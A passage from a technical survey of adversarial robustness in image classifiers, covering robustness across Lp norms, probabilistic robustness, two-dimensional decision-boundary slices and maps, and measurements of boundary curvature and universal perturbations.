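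In the group, 12 networks were trained against L-infinity perturbations. One scored 0% under all three norms in the table. The other 11 averaged 61% under L-infinity and 10% under L1. The size of this gap depends partly on the budgets, since no L1 budget is equivalent to an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker switch 12 of the 3,072 coordinates from 0 to 1, a change with an L2 norm of about 3.5. Training against small changes to every coordinate evidently gives little protection against such large changes to a few.

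Training against several norms at once doesn't necessarily produce a better worst-case score than training against one. The network trained against all three norms scores 36.0% on its worst norm, while the ResNet-18 trained only against L2 scores 43.6%. Differences in architecture and training method may explain this result, so it is not evidence against multi-norm training in general. A network's lowest score across the three norms is only an upper bound on its accuracy against an attacker who can pick a norm for each image, because different images may fail under different norms.

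Networks trained against the same norm can still differ widely in their robustness to other norms. All ten ImageNet networks were trained against L-infinity, and two of them scored 51.3% and 45.3% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The same two scored 31.3% and 4.8% at an L2 budget of 3, and 40.7% and 8.1% at an L1 budget of 40. The gap between them was 26 points in L2 and 33 in L1, but only 6 in L-infinity, the only one of the three norms that RobustBench reports for ImageNet.

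*Auto-ART* (April 2026) also compared norms, on ten CIFAR-10 networks from the L-infinity ranking. Its headline figure is a gap of 23.5 percentage points, but this is hard to use. The abstract calls it the gap between average and worst-case robustness, while the results section gives 11.2 points for that gap and describes 23.5 as the fall from the L-infinity score to the worst norm. The paper tested L1 with a single attack and L2 with two older ones, and it lists several budgets for each norm without making clear which produced the headline figure. It found these networks least robust under L1, which agrees with the results of Scionis and colleagues, but their numbers are a better guide to how much robustness falls under other norms.

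Testing against more kinds of attack lowers worst-case accuracy further. *Auto-ART* cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When scored only on its worst result, each network was less accurate than random guessing.

### Random perturbations instead of the worst one

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if any perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification, however rare such perturbations are. Probabilistic robustness instead measures the probability that a correctly classified input x keeps its correct label when a perturbation is drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as uniform noise of up to γ on every coordinate.

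Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities for 229 networks. The table shows three ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. The noise columns are averages over the images that each network labelled correctly without noise.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise, γ = 0.03 | Noise, γ = 0.08 | Noise, γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 47.07% |
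| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 94.85% |

The ordinary network misclassifies every image under AutoAttack but keeps the correct label under almost 98% of small random perturbations. Both results are consistent with a decision boundary that is close in only a few directions, since random noise rarely points in one of them.

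The 97.64% is an average, so it doesn't show how images differ. For about 10% of the images that the ordinary network labels correctly, more than 1% of the random perturbations cause an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the share of images that stay above a chosen probability.

They conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness as a side effect, since it beats methods designed for that purpose in most of their tests. This conclusion depends on excluding images that a network mislabels even without noise, which they justify by arguing that being consistently wrong is not robustness. If we count those images as errors, the ordinary network is right about 93% of the time at γ = 0.03 and the adversarially trained one about 84%. At γ = 0.08 the figures are about 72% and 82%, so these curves cross too. For light noise, the network trained on uniform noise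 is the most accurate of the three, at about 93.3%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the probabilistic measure is more relevant to practice, because many applications only need to keep the risk of error below some threshold. This is reasonable when the perturbations come from a source such as sensor noise and the chosen distribution resembles it. An attacker, however, searches for a perturbation instead of sampling from such a distribution. If one perturbation in a million changes the label, a test with 10,000 random samples has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a gradient attack may find one in a few steps.

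## Drawing decision boundaries in two dimensions

Robust accuracy and mean distance summarise how far the decision boundary is from a set of images, but not where it runs or which classes lie beyond it, so researchers also draw the boundary in two dimensions. A two-dimensional picture of a CIFAR-10 network's input space leaves out 3,070 of the 3,072 dimensions, so what it shows depends heavily on which two it keeps. A slice shows the network's predicted labels on a plane through input space, usually near one image. A decision boundary map arranges a whole dataset in two dimensions and fills in the predicted labels between the data points.

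### How to draw a slice

The recipe has five steps:

1. Choose an input x as the centre, and two directions in input space.
2. Make the directions orthogonal and scale each to length 1. If d₁ already has length 1 and the second direction is b, subtract (b·d₁)d₁ from b and divide the result by its length to get d₂. With d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b = (3, 4, 0), the subtraction leaves (0, 4, 0), so d₂ is (0, 1, 0).
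3. Run the network on x + u·d₁ + v·d₂ for a grid of values of u and v. A grid of 200 by 200 points takes 40,000 passes.
4. Colour each grid point by the label.
5. Outline the perturbation budget, and shade the points at which any coordinate is below 0 or above 1.

Because the directions are orthogonal and have length 1, the perturbation at (u, v) has an L2 norm of √(u² + v²). If both axes have the same scale, an L2 budget is a circle and a ruler gives correct L2 distances. In other norms, the size of a perturbation also depends on its direction. An L-infinity budget appears as a polygon, which is rarely a square. If d₁ changes every coordinate by the same amount, as an FGSM step does, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 reaches 1.74 along that axis. Along a typical random direction it reaches only about 0.47, because the largest of the 3,072 coordinates is about 3.7 times the typical size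 and hits the limit first.

Much of the boundary in a slice can lie at pixel values that no image can have, so the shading is also needed to show which parts are reachable. When Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary along random directions within the subspaces they studied, they kept only crossings at valid pixel values. This could exclude up to 60% of the directions for an ordinarily trained network.

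In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) plot a logit gap instead of the label. The gap is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so the decision boundary is the contour where it equals zero. They prefer the gap to the cross-entropy loss, which has no contour marking the boundary and leaves large areas of the plot blank where the network is confident.

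The gap contours also show behaviour that the boundary alone does not. Fawzi and colleagues' survey shows that a highly nonlinear function can have a flat boundary. For example, the boundary of F(x) = (x₂ − 0.5)(1 + 10x₁²) is the straight line x₂ = 0.5, but at x₂ = 0.6, F is 0.1 where x₁ = 0 and 1.1 where x₁ = 1. A slice coloured only by label would look the same as one for a linear classifier with that boundary.

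### Attack directions and random directions

Plots often use an attack's direction for one axis and a random orthogonal direction for the other. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016) and Liu and colleagues (2017) drew early plots of this kind. To compare directions, Yu and colleagues drew one plane with random axes and three with an axis taken from the gradient of an attack's loss. The boundary was far from the image on the random plane, but on the other three it was sometimes so close that changing each coordinate by one brightness step could cross it.

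They also compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and about 90% accuracy on unmodified images, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially. Under an L-infinity attack of 8/255, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0% and the adversarially trained network's to 44.71%. Plots of the loss around each network's trained weights looked much alike, so at least for this pair, this kind of plot, which is common in deep learning, did not show the difference in robustness. When the researchers varied the image instead, the loss had a narrow valley around the image for the ordinary network and a wide, flat one for the adversarially trained network.

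### Why a random slice may show only one colour

Suppose that the boundary is flat and at a distance r from the image, and let n be the unit vector pointing straight at it. As in the search that uses labels alone, the distance t to the boundary along a unit direction d₁ is r divided by the cosine of the angle between d₁ and n, which equals d₁·n:

t = r / (d₁·n)

The squares of a unit vector's components add up to 1, so in 3,072 dimensions a random unit vector's squared component along n is 1/3,072 on average. The component's typical size is 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, which explains the factor of 55 given earlier for random noise. If r is 0.1, the crossing is at an L2 distance of about 5.5, a typical change of 25 brightness steps per coordinate.

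The distance to the crossing varies widely between random directions. Because the component along n follows a nearly normal distribution, the crossing is within 34r for a tenth of directions, beyond 82r for half, and beyond 440r for a tenth.

Some directions in a plane through the image point more nearly towards the boundary than others. If the boundary is a distance r from the image in a 3,072-dimensional input space, the nearest crossing on a random plane is typically about √(3,072/2) = 39 times r away. A circular plot with a radius of 10r would include the boundary on about one random plane in five million. On the others, it would show a single colour, even if r were tiny.

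Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved the general rule in *Robustness of classifiers*. If an attacker may search only a random subspace of m dimensions, the shortest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times the boundary distance, where d is the dimension of the input space. They tested the rule on four networks, with 1,000 images each and subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. The measured averages were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. These subspaces had at least about eight dimensions, so the test doesn't directly cover a single direction or a plane, for which the theory predicts more variation.

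One of their examples is a photograph that an ImageNet network labelled "cauliflower". For this network √d is about 400, and the random noise needed to change the label to "artichoke" was clearly visible. When the researchers searched a random ten-dimensional subspace for the best perturbation, the change was much harder to see.

The proof covers curved boundaries only if they curve very little. With two classes, 3,072 coordinates and one random direction, it gives a guarantee that holds with 80% probability only if the boundary nowhere bends more sharply than a sphere with a radius of about 17 million times r. Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues drew slices along the shortest perturbation and a random direction. The boundary looked almost straight except at corners where the regions of different classes met.

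In two of the three plots of these slices, which Fawzi and colleagues reprinted in their survey, the horizontal axis spans 250 to 350 times the distance to the boundary, while the vertical axis spans only 5 to 15 times that distance. Compressing the horizontal axis exaggerates any bend, so the boundary, which looks nearly straight in these plots, really is nearly straight on those planes. But the survey also shows planes, drawn with equal scales, on which the boundary bends sharply. A straight line on a random slice is therefore weak evidence that the whole boundary is flat.

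### When the gradient chooses the wrong plane

A slice along a gradient is useful only if the gradient points towards the boundary. If gradient masking has made the gradient uninformative, its direction may be little better than a random one, and a fragile image appears to have a wide safe region around it.

In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a fixed filter modelled on the retina in front of an image classifier. They drew two-dimensional slices with one axis along a smoothed gradient, averaged over 10 samples, and the other along a random orthogonal direction. With the filter, the region of the correct label was roughly circular and kept its shape through 100 steps of PGD. They suggest that this shape helps explain the model's robustness.

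Their other results leave open the possibility that the filter may mask gradients rather than make the networks more robust. The filter's advantage disappeared when training let gradients pass through it. When they added noise during training, two of the three filtered networks were also more accurate under PGD than under the one-step FGSM attack (83% against 76%, and 85% against 79%). If the two attacks had the same budget, this is one of Athalye and colleagues' signs of gradient masking. The slice can't show which explanation is right, because it depends on the same gradients.

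### Slices along two adversarial directions

Using attack directions for both axes shows more of the nearby boundary. Paiton and colleagues first search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one orthogonal to it, and continue in the same way. One of their slices uses two of these directions to plot the inputs around a dog photograph. Each class has its own colour, and the axes show the L2 lengths of the perturbations.

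If the boundary were perfectly flat and the first search exact, the second search would find no crossing, because every direction orthogonal to the shortest path runs parallel to the boundary. So a second crossing means that the boundary bends, another class's boundary is nearby, or the first search missed the shortest path. If the first direction is only 10 degrees off, an orthogonal direction can reach the same flat boundary at a distance of r/sin 10°, or about 5.8r. The limits on pixel values can also cause such an error in the first direction.

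Paiton and colleagues also drew slices of an ordinarily trained network, but they looked for unusual planes in which the boundary was much further away between the attack directions than along them. One axis of each plane was an attack direction, and they chose the other so that the plane included the furthest boundary point they had sampled. The plots therefore show how far away the boundary can be, but not how often it is that far away.

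Any slice built from attack directions over-represents the places where the boundary is close. This is helpful for studying attacks, but the area of each colour is a poor guide to how much of the surrounding input space has that label.

### The plane through three images

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) drew planes through three images. For images x₁, x₂ and x₃, the starting directions are x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₁, and the usual step makes them orthogonal. Points inside the triangle are blends of the three images, so their pixel values are always valid, but points outside it may have invalid values.

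A plane far from any real image would be less informative. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* proves that when a sufficiently smooth network receives an image of random pixels, its output is very likely to be close to the median output for all such images. This effect strengthens as the number of pixels increases, so most random images would produce similar outputs.

The researchers trained three architectures twice each, with different random seeds, and compared their decision regions on a plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird. The two runs of each architecture produced similar regions, while different architectures produced visibly different ones. Runs were especially similar for wide networks, which have more units or channels in each layer.

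Somepalli and colleagues found that both very narrow and very wide networks had relatively few regions, which changed little between runs. Near the width at which a network can barely fit its training data, the regions broke into many small pieces that differed from run to run. Test error can also peak near this width and then fall again as the network grows, a pattern called double descent.

These planes are better for comparing overall layout than for measuring robustness, because the images are so far apart. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.25 in a typical coordinate, the L2 distance between them is about 14. On a plot that draws this distance as 300 screen pixels, the usual L2 budget of 0.5 is a circle of radius 11 pixels, and a boundary 0.1 away from an image is only 2 pixels from it. Two networks with very different robust accuracy could look almost identical on such a plot.

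### Exact slices of piecewise-linear networks

A grid can miss a region that is narrower than the spacing between its points. SplineCam, which Humayun and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead computes the boundary on a chosen plane exactly. It works for piecewise-linear networks, such as those built from ReLUs, because each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. The principle extends through the later layers:

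1. Cut the plotting area along the first layer's switching lines. Within each of the resulting polygons, the first layer is linear.
2. In each polygon, find the lines along which the second layer's ReLUs switch, and cut again. Repeat this for every later layer.
3. In each final polygon, all the logits are linear in u and v. Draw the line segment, if there is one, along which the two highest logits tie.

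A network with two ReLUs, max(u, 0) and max(v, 0), can have the logit difference F = max(u, 0) + max(v, 0) − 1. The lines u = 0 and v = 0 divide the plane into quarters. The boundary is the segment u + v = 1 where both u and v are positive, the vertical line u = 1 where only u is positive, and the horizontal line v = 1 where only v is positive. F is −1 where both are negative, so there is no boundary there. The three pieces join at (1, 0) and (0, 1) to form a line with two bends.

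Drawing decision boundaries is much easier in a plane than in the whole input space. One hundred straight lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations a complete verifier may have to check. Deeper layers divide these regions further, so the amount of computation still grows with the size of the network.

Exact computation removes the grid's errors, but someone still has to choose the plane. Paiton and colleagues describe SplineCam's domains as hand-picked. If an exact picture shows one label across a disc, no perturbation in that disc changes the label, but one just outside the plane still might.

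### From a dataset to a decision boundary map

A slice shows the surroundings of one image or a few. A decision boundary map is an attempt to show how a network divides the space around an entire dataset. Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026), in *ShapDBM*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Project the dataset to two dimensions, so that each image becomes a point in the plane. Popular methods are t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep similar images close together.
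2. Train an inverse projection, a function that takes a point in the plane and returns an input of the original size. Training minimises the difference between each image and the input that comes back from its point.
3. Lay a grid of pixels over the plane and use the inverse projection to create an input for each pixel. Most of these inputs are synthetic, since no image in the dataset has that position.
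4. Run the network on each input and colour the pixel by the predicted label.

A map assigns one label to every pixel, whereas an ordinary scatterplot of the projected images has no labels in the gaps, and its points can cover one another. Some methods sample several random positions within each pixel and use the most common label. The strength of the colour can also show how large that majority is.

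Methods differ mainly in how they learn the two projections. Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) describe several in *LCIP*. NNinv trains a neural network to invert any projection the user chooses. SSNP trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, so one system learns both projections. It also trains on automatically generated labels. Supervised decision boundary maps (SDBM) build on SSNP. DeepView adapts UMAP so that the classifier influences the arrangement of the points, and uses a modified UMAP for the inverse. According to Watkin and colleagues, DeepView is very slow, but it was the only method that had been used on all of CIFAR-10.

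### How accurately maps match the classifier

Poor projections can make a good classifier look bad. Watkin and colleagues trained a network that correctly labelled 95.3% of images in SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. A standard map broke the network's decision regions into many small fragments. Only 25.3% of the data points fell on a pixel whose colour matched the network's prediction for them, a share the researchers call map accuracy. The fragments came largely from the map, but a reader could easily have blamed the network.

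In the first step, ShapDBM projects Shapley values instead of the images themselves. A pixel's Shapley value measures how much it contributes to the classifier's output. ShapDBM estimates this value for each pixel of each image by comparing the output with and without the pixel for many subsets of the other pixels. Two photographs of a 2 in different colours may be far apart in input space but have similar Shapley values if the network relies on the same strokes in both. ShapDBM trains the inverse projection to return ordinary images, so that the network can classify them.

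The researchers compared the two kinds of map on three datasets. CIFAR-4 contains the airplane, cat, deer and ship images from CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Map accuracy, projecting images | Map accuracy, projecting Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The improvement on SVHN is large, but the new method scores lower on the other two datasets. Initial maps of all ten CIFAR-10 classes had accuracy below 20%, so the researchers left the full dataset for later work. Computing the map for SVHN took about 21 hours, although a subset of 10,000 images gave similar accuracy in about three.

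Watkin and colleagues prefer the Shapley map of CIFAR-4 despite its lower score, because its regions are less fragmented. This is a weak reason to trust the map. Shapley values depend on the classifier's output, so they tend to group images with the same prediction before the map is coloured, and the compact regions are partly a result of using them. Map accuracy is measured only at pixels that contain data points, so it doesn't cover the synthetic inputs between them.

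Maps can still help researchers find things worth investigating. The SVHN map had several separate regions for the digits 3 and 7, and the researchers found that these corresponded to bright digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on bright ones. They then filtered the images of those two digits to keep only the edges, and reported a 1.3% gain in accuracy. The finding about brightness doesn't depend on this gain, which is hard to interpret because a deployed system would not know which images show a 3 or a 7.

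Separate regions on a map may also be connected in input space, just as a cross-section through both arms of a horseshoe shows two pieces. Fawzi and colleagues cite experiments in which each class's region appeared to be connected. An isolated region on a map or slice is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned a separate region.

### Why a map reaches only a surface

An inverse projection computes an input from only the two coordinates of a point in the plane. As those coordinates vary smoothly, the input moves over a surface. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that all existing inverse projections produced a fixed, surface-like structure with an intrinsic dimension close to two. A decision boundary map therefore shows only where the real boundary crosses that surface.

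The surface curves through the data, so it may be more relevant than a random plane, but training doesn't turn it towards the nearest boundary. If its orientation at some image were random, the earlier calculation would apply, and for a CIFAR-10 network the nearest crossing on the surface would typically be about 39 times as far away as the true nearest boundary. The map could therefore show no adversarial examples even if every image had one very close to it.

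LCIP lets the user move the surface. An encoder network uses 16 numbers to encode the information about each image that the projection lost, and a decoder creates an input from these numbers and the two map coordinates. During training, a third network learns to predict the map coordinates from the 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make this prediction inaccurate, which keeps the numbers from repeating what the map already contains. For a position without an image, LCIP estimates the 16 numbers from those of nearby images.

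The user picks a position on the map and a target image, then uses a slider to pull the input at that position towards the target. Nearby positions are pulled too, but less with distance, at a rate set by a width σ. A position σ away receives 61% of the pull, and one 3σ away receives about 1%. In the main demonstration, the user makes a picture of a frowning dog smile without changing which dog it is.

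At any one setting, LCIP still produces a surface. By changing the settings, a user can examine inputs that a fixed map would never include. But the decoder receives only 18 numbers in total, so it can't reach most of a 3,072-dimensional space, and its training favours plausible images over the small, unusual changes that attacks exploit.

### Why distances on a map are not Lp distances

Even on the surface, equal distances on the map can correspond to different distances between inputs. Suppose the classifier is F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and the inverse projection of a one-dimensional map turns position t into the input (1, t²). The input (1, 1) is at t = 1, and the boundary is at t = 0.71, where the input is (1, 0.5). These points are 0.29 apart on the map, but the L2 distance between the inputs is 0.5. Another step of 0.29 along the map, from 0.71 to 0.41, changes the input by only 0.33.

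The shortest path from (1, 1) to the boundary has an L2 length of 0.40, not 0.29 or 0.5. It ends at (0.76, 0.68), which this map doesn't include, so converting map distances to the right units would not give the correct distance.

The input reconstructed from a pixel may also be quite different from the image that projects there. On CIFAR-4, the reconstructed inputs did not resemble the original images with either version of the map. This is a problem for measuring robustness, because the boundary distance is measured from a particular image, while the pixel's colour comes from a different input. Watkin and colleagues don't see the mismatch as a problem, because it lets them test the classifier further from the data.

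Some maps estimate each synthetic input's distance to the boundary in the original space and show it through the strength of the colour. This avoids measuring distances on the map, but the estimates apply only to the synthetic inputs. Researchers still have to run an attack or compute a certificate for an actual image to learn how robust it is.

The table compares the pictures described above.

| Picture | What it preserves | What it distorts or hides | What it can support |
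|---|---|---|---|
| Slice along an attack direction and a random one | Labels at the plotted inputs, and L2 distances in the plane | Bends and nearer crossings in other directions | An upper bound on one image's boundary distance |
| Slice along two random directions | The same | Usually the nearest boundary | A check of some large random changes to one image |
| Slice along two adversarial directions | The same | How common nearby boundaries are, since it seeks them out | A view of several nearby crossings and the classes beyond them |
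| Plane through three images | The same | Boundaries very close to an image, which are too small to see | Comparisons of architectures and training runs |
| Exact slice | The complete boundary within the plotted area | Everything outside the plane | Proof that the label does or doesn't change within that area |
| Decision boundary map | Some of the dataset's grouping, and the labels of synthetic inputs | Distances, areas and connections between regions | A search for groups of inputs that deserve a closer look |

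## What has been measured about the shape of decision boundaries

A network's decision boundary looks almost straight on some slices through input space and bends sharply on others. A slice can't show which is typical, so researchers have also measured the boundary's curvature and counted how many directions from an image lead to a nearby boundary. The results help decide between several explanations of adversarial examples, because each predicts a different shape.

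### Curvature and the shape operator

A circle of radius r has a curvature of 1/r, and a straight line has a curvature of 0. The curvature of any other curve at a point is that of the circle that fits it best there. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. For example, a cylinder is curved around its axis but straight along it. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) describes this bending with perpendicular principal directions, each with its own principal curvature.

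Curvature is positive here where the boundary bends around the input and negative where it bends away. For example, the boundary x₃ = x₁² − 0.5x₂² rises around an input just above the origin along x₁, with curvature 2, and falls away from it along x₂, with curvature −1. The mean curvature is the average of the two, 0.5.

At its nearest point to an input, a boundary can't curve around the input with a radius of curvature smaller than the distance between them, because another boundary point would then be nearer. For example, the parabola that misled DeepFool has a radius of curvature of 0.5 directly below the input, but the input is 0.9 away, so the nearest point must be somewhere else.

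A boundary in a space of d dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures at each point, or 3,071 for CIFAR-10. To compute them, let F be the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit, and let n be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. As a point moves along the boundary, n turns. The shape operator is the matrix that gives the rate of turning for each direction of movement:

−P H P / |∇F|, where P = I − nnᵀ

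H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, and P removes the part of a vector that points off the boundary. The eigenvectors of this matrix that lie along the boundary are the principal directions, and their eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. In the example, F = x₃ − x₁² + 0.5x₂². At the origin its gradient is (0, 0, 1) and its second derivatives are −2, 1 and 0, which gives curvatures of 2 and −1. The remaining eigenvalue, 0, belongs to n and is not a principal curvature.

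The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and bends only at the creases between them. The network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so they can't be used to measure this bending. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with ELUs, which are smoother. Earlier researchers compared gradients at points a small distance apart.

### Fifty directions to a nearby boundary

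Paiton and colleagues measured distances to the decision boundary from 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks labelled correctly. For each of two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, they compared an ordinarily trained network with an adversarially trained one. For each image, they used the same search as for their slices, repeatedly finding the shortest perturbation perpendicular to the earlier ones until they had 50. They also chose 100 random directions within the subspace that these perturbations span and located the boundary along each by bisection.

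The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary beyond a given L2 distance. The counts follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for the first ten directions.

| L2 distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
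| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

For the ordinary network, a boundary lay within 0.25 along the tenth direction for 89 of the 100 images. Moving in a random direction, one would typically have to go about 5.5 to reach a flat boundary 0.1 away. The distances kept growing slowly up to the fiftieth direction, with most of the growth in the first few. In directions between the chosen ones, the boundary was usually not much further away.

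Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular adversarial directions for every CIFAR-10 image. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine boundaries around an image, all of them flat, so an exact search would find at most nine such directions. An inexact search could find a few more, but 50 is hard to explain unless the boundary bends.

Because the search is greedy, each length is only an upper bound, and an error in one direction affects all later ones. The finding that the boundary is close in many directions still holds, since every perturbation found changed the label. The comparison between networks is less certain, because a search that works badly on adversarially trained networks would exaggerate their distances.

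The sampling between directions is more seriously limited because Paiton and colleagues excluded crossings at invalid pixel values. These made up as much as 40% of all crossings, even for the adversarially trained network. Longer perturbations are more likely to leave the valid range, so the remaining crossings probably make the boundary look closer than it is along a typical direction in the subspace.

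This problem was worse on MNIST, where many pixels are already fully black or white. For the ordinary network, about 90% of the crossings in a six-dimensional subspace were invalid, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images. The evidence for large subspaces with a nearby boundary therefore comes mainly from 100 CIFAR-10 images.

### How training changes the bending and the neighbouring classes

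Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature around 50 of the images, using ten adversarial directions for each. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. For the ordinary network the mean curvature tended to be negative, so on balance the wrong class's region bulged towards the image. The boundary curved more along the adversarial directions than along random ones.

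Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images, and moved it farther from them. In the paper's results, the median distance along the first direction was just over 0.1 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one, although the abstract can be read as saying that distances fell.

The two ordinary networks had very similar distances to the decision boundary despite their different sizes, while the boundary was farther away for the adversarially trained WideResNet than for the adversarially trained ResNet. Training method affected the distance much more than architecture did, though both architectures belong to the same family. Repeating the curvature measurements on the WideResNets gave similar results, but only ten images were tested, with eight directions each.

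The researchers also recorded which class lay beyond the boundary in each of the 50 directions. They measured the variety of these classes with entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and rises as the classes become more numerous and more evenly represented. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten original classes in ResNet-50, and the average rose from 1.52 to 1.70. In the WideResNet, it raised the entropy for six classes, and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66.

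Paiton and colleagues conclude that, after adversarial training, the classes nearest to an image depend less on similarity of meaning. Another possibility is that the 50 directions reach further and so meet more classes. The perturbations themselves became more meaningful. For example, some images of boats that the network mistook for cars had acquired shapes like wheels.

### Random noise around an adversarial example

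He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, studied the boundary starting from adversarial examples. They tested a defence that, like randomised smoothing, takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Against a standard minimum-norm attack, this vote restored the correct label for 71% of the CIFAR-10 images and 95% of the MNIST images they tested.

He et al. found that a small step in nearly every direction returned an adversarial example just across the boundary to its original class. If the boundary were flat, at most half of random perturbations would do this. The original class must therefore surround the example on most sides, as it would if the wrong class's region bulged towards the original image. The negative mean curvature measured by Paiton et al. is consistent with this shape.

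A boundary can look straight on every random slice and still bend enough to change the effect of random noise, because noise moves the input along all 3,071 principal directions at once. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each direction, the boundary departs from a flat one by about half of σ² times the sum of the principal curvatures. In the CIFAR-10 test, σ was about 0.012. A mean curvature of only −0.06, the curvature of a sphere with a radius of about 18, would shift the boundary by as much as the noise typically moves the input towards it.

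A somewhat larger perturbation can reach a part of the wrong class's region that withstands random noise. Warren He and colleagues designed an attack that had to succeed at 20 points at once, the adversarial example itself and 19 random points around it. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations had an average L2 length of about 0.25, compared with 0.18 for the standard attack. A classifier that takes a vote over nearby points had 71% accuracy against the standard attack and 5% against this one.

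They then followed 1,000 random directions from each CIFAR-10 input until the label changed. Unaltered images were further from the boundary than adversarial examples in most directions and had more varied neighbouring classes. A small network trained on these distances and classes could usually distinguish the two. The CIFAR-10 test used only 100 examples, and the attack was not designed to fool this network, so the result is weak evidence for a defence.

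Paiton and colleagues object that He and colleagues' directions were not perpendicular, because clipping pixels to the valid range changes the angles between the directions. They checked 100 MNIST images and found no exactly perpendicular pairs. This undermines He and colleagues' claim to have covered the whole input space evenly. It affects their comparison between unaltered and adversarial inputs less, since both went through the same procedure.

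### Curved directions that many images share

A universal perturbation is a single vector that changes a network's labels for most images when added to them. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) asked what shape of decision boundary would make such a vector possible.

The first model treats the boundary near each image as flat. If the shortest paths from different images to the boundary all lie close to one m-dimensional subspace, then most labels can be changed by adding or subtracting a vector from that subspace whose length is on the order of √m times the distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is 9. For deep networks, m is larger than the number of classes, and the model predicts longer perturbations than the ones attacks find.

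The second model lets the boundary bend. Suppose that it wraps around most images along the same m directions. Moving along any of these directions then brings an image up against the rising boundary. If the boundary distance is the unit of length and κ measures the curvature, the required length is roughly

1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

With κ = 0.25 and m = 50, this is about 2.6 boundary distances, compared with about 7 for the flat model.

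To test the second model, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used LeNet, a small network, and 100 CIFAR-10 training images. They found the boundary point nearest each image, averaged the second derivatives at these points, and kept the directions with the largest positive average curvature. The boundary also tended to curve around new images along these directions. They then drew random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which ordinary random noise changes most labels. Adding these vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of the validation images. An earlier algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a similar success rate.

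The subspace contains many different universal perturbations, which helps explain why retraining a network on some of them gave little protection against others. The most strongly curved subspaces of LeNet and of a second architecture overlapped, so a perturbation made for one network can work on another.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) likewise found a few strongly curved directions, shared across images, and a nearly flat boundary in all the others. The most strongly curved directions looked like small striped patches, similar to edge-detecting filters. The paper's curvature values skewed negative, as Paiton and colleagues' later did. This is compatible with the work on universal perturbations, which requires positive curvature in only a few directions, whereas the mean curvature is taken over thousands.

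Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong. They tested two of them on spheres, where the curvature is 1/r for radius r. The errors they report for a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues are exactly what one extra zero eigenvalue would produce. In ten dimensions with a radius of 0.1, for example, nine curvatures of 10 and one zero give the reported average error of 1.0. In 3,072 dimensions, the extra zero would change the mean by only 0.03%.

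The other formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, has a larger problem. As printed, it uses the gradient without first scaling it to length 1, and its errors on large spheres are very large. The 2017 work on universal perturbations describes the projection correctly but doesn't divide by the length of the gradient, which changes the size of the curvature at each point but not its sign. This omission doesn't undermine the central finding, because the finding depends on the sign and the perturbations did change most labels.

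### The boundary moves towards images during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the distance from images to the decision boundary during training, whereas the measurements above describe finished networks. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they ran DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images and averaged the lengths of the perturbations.

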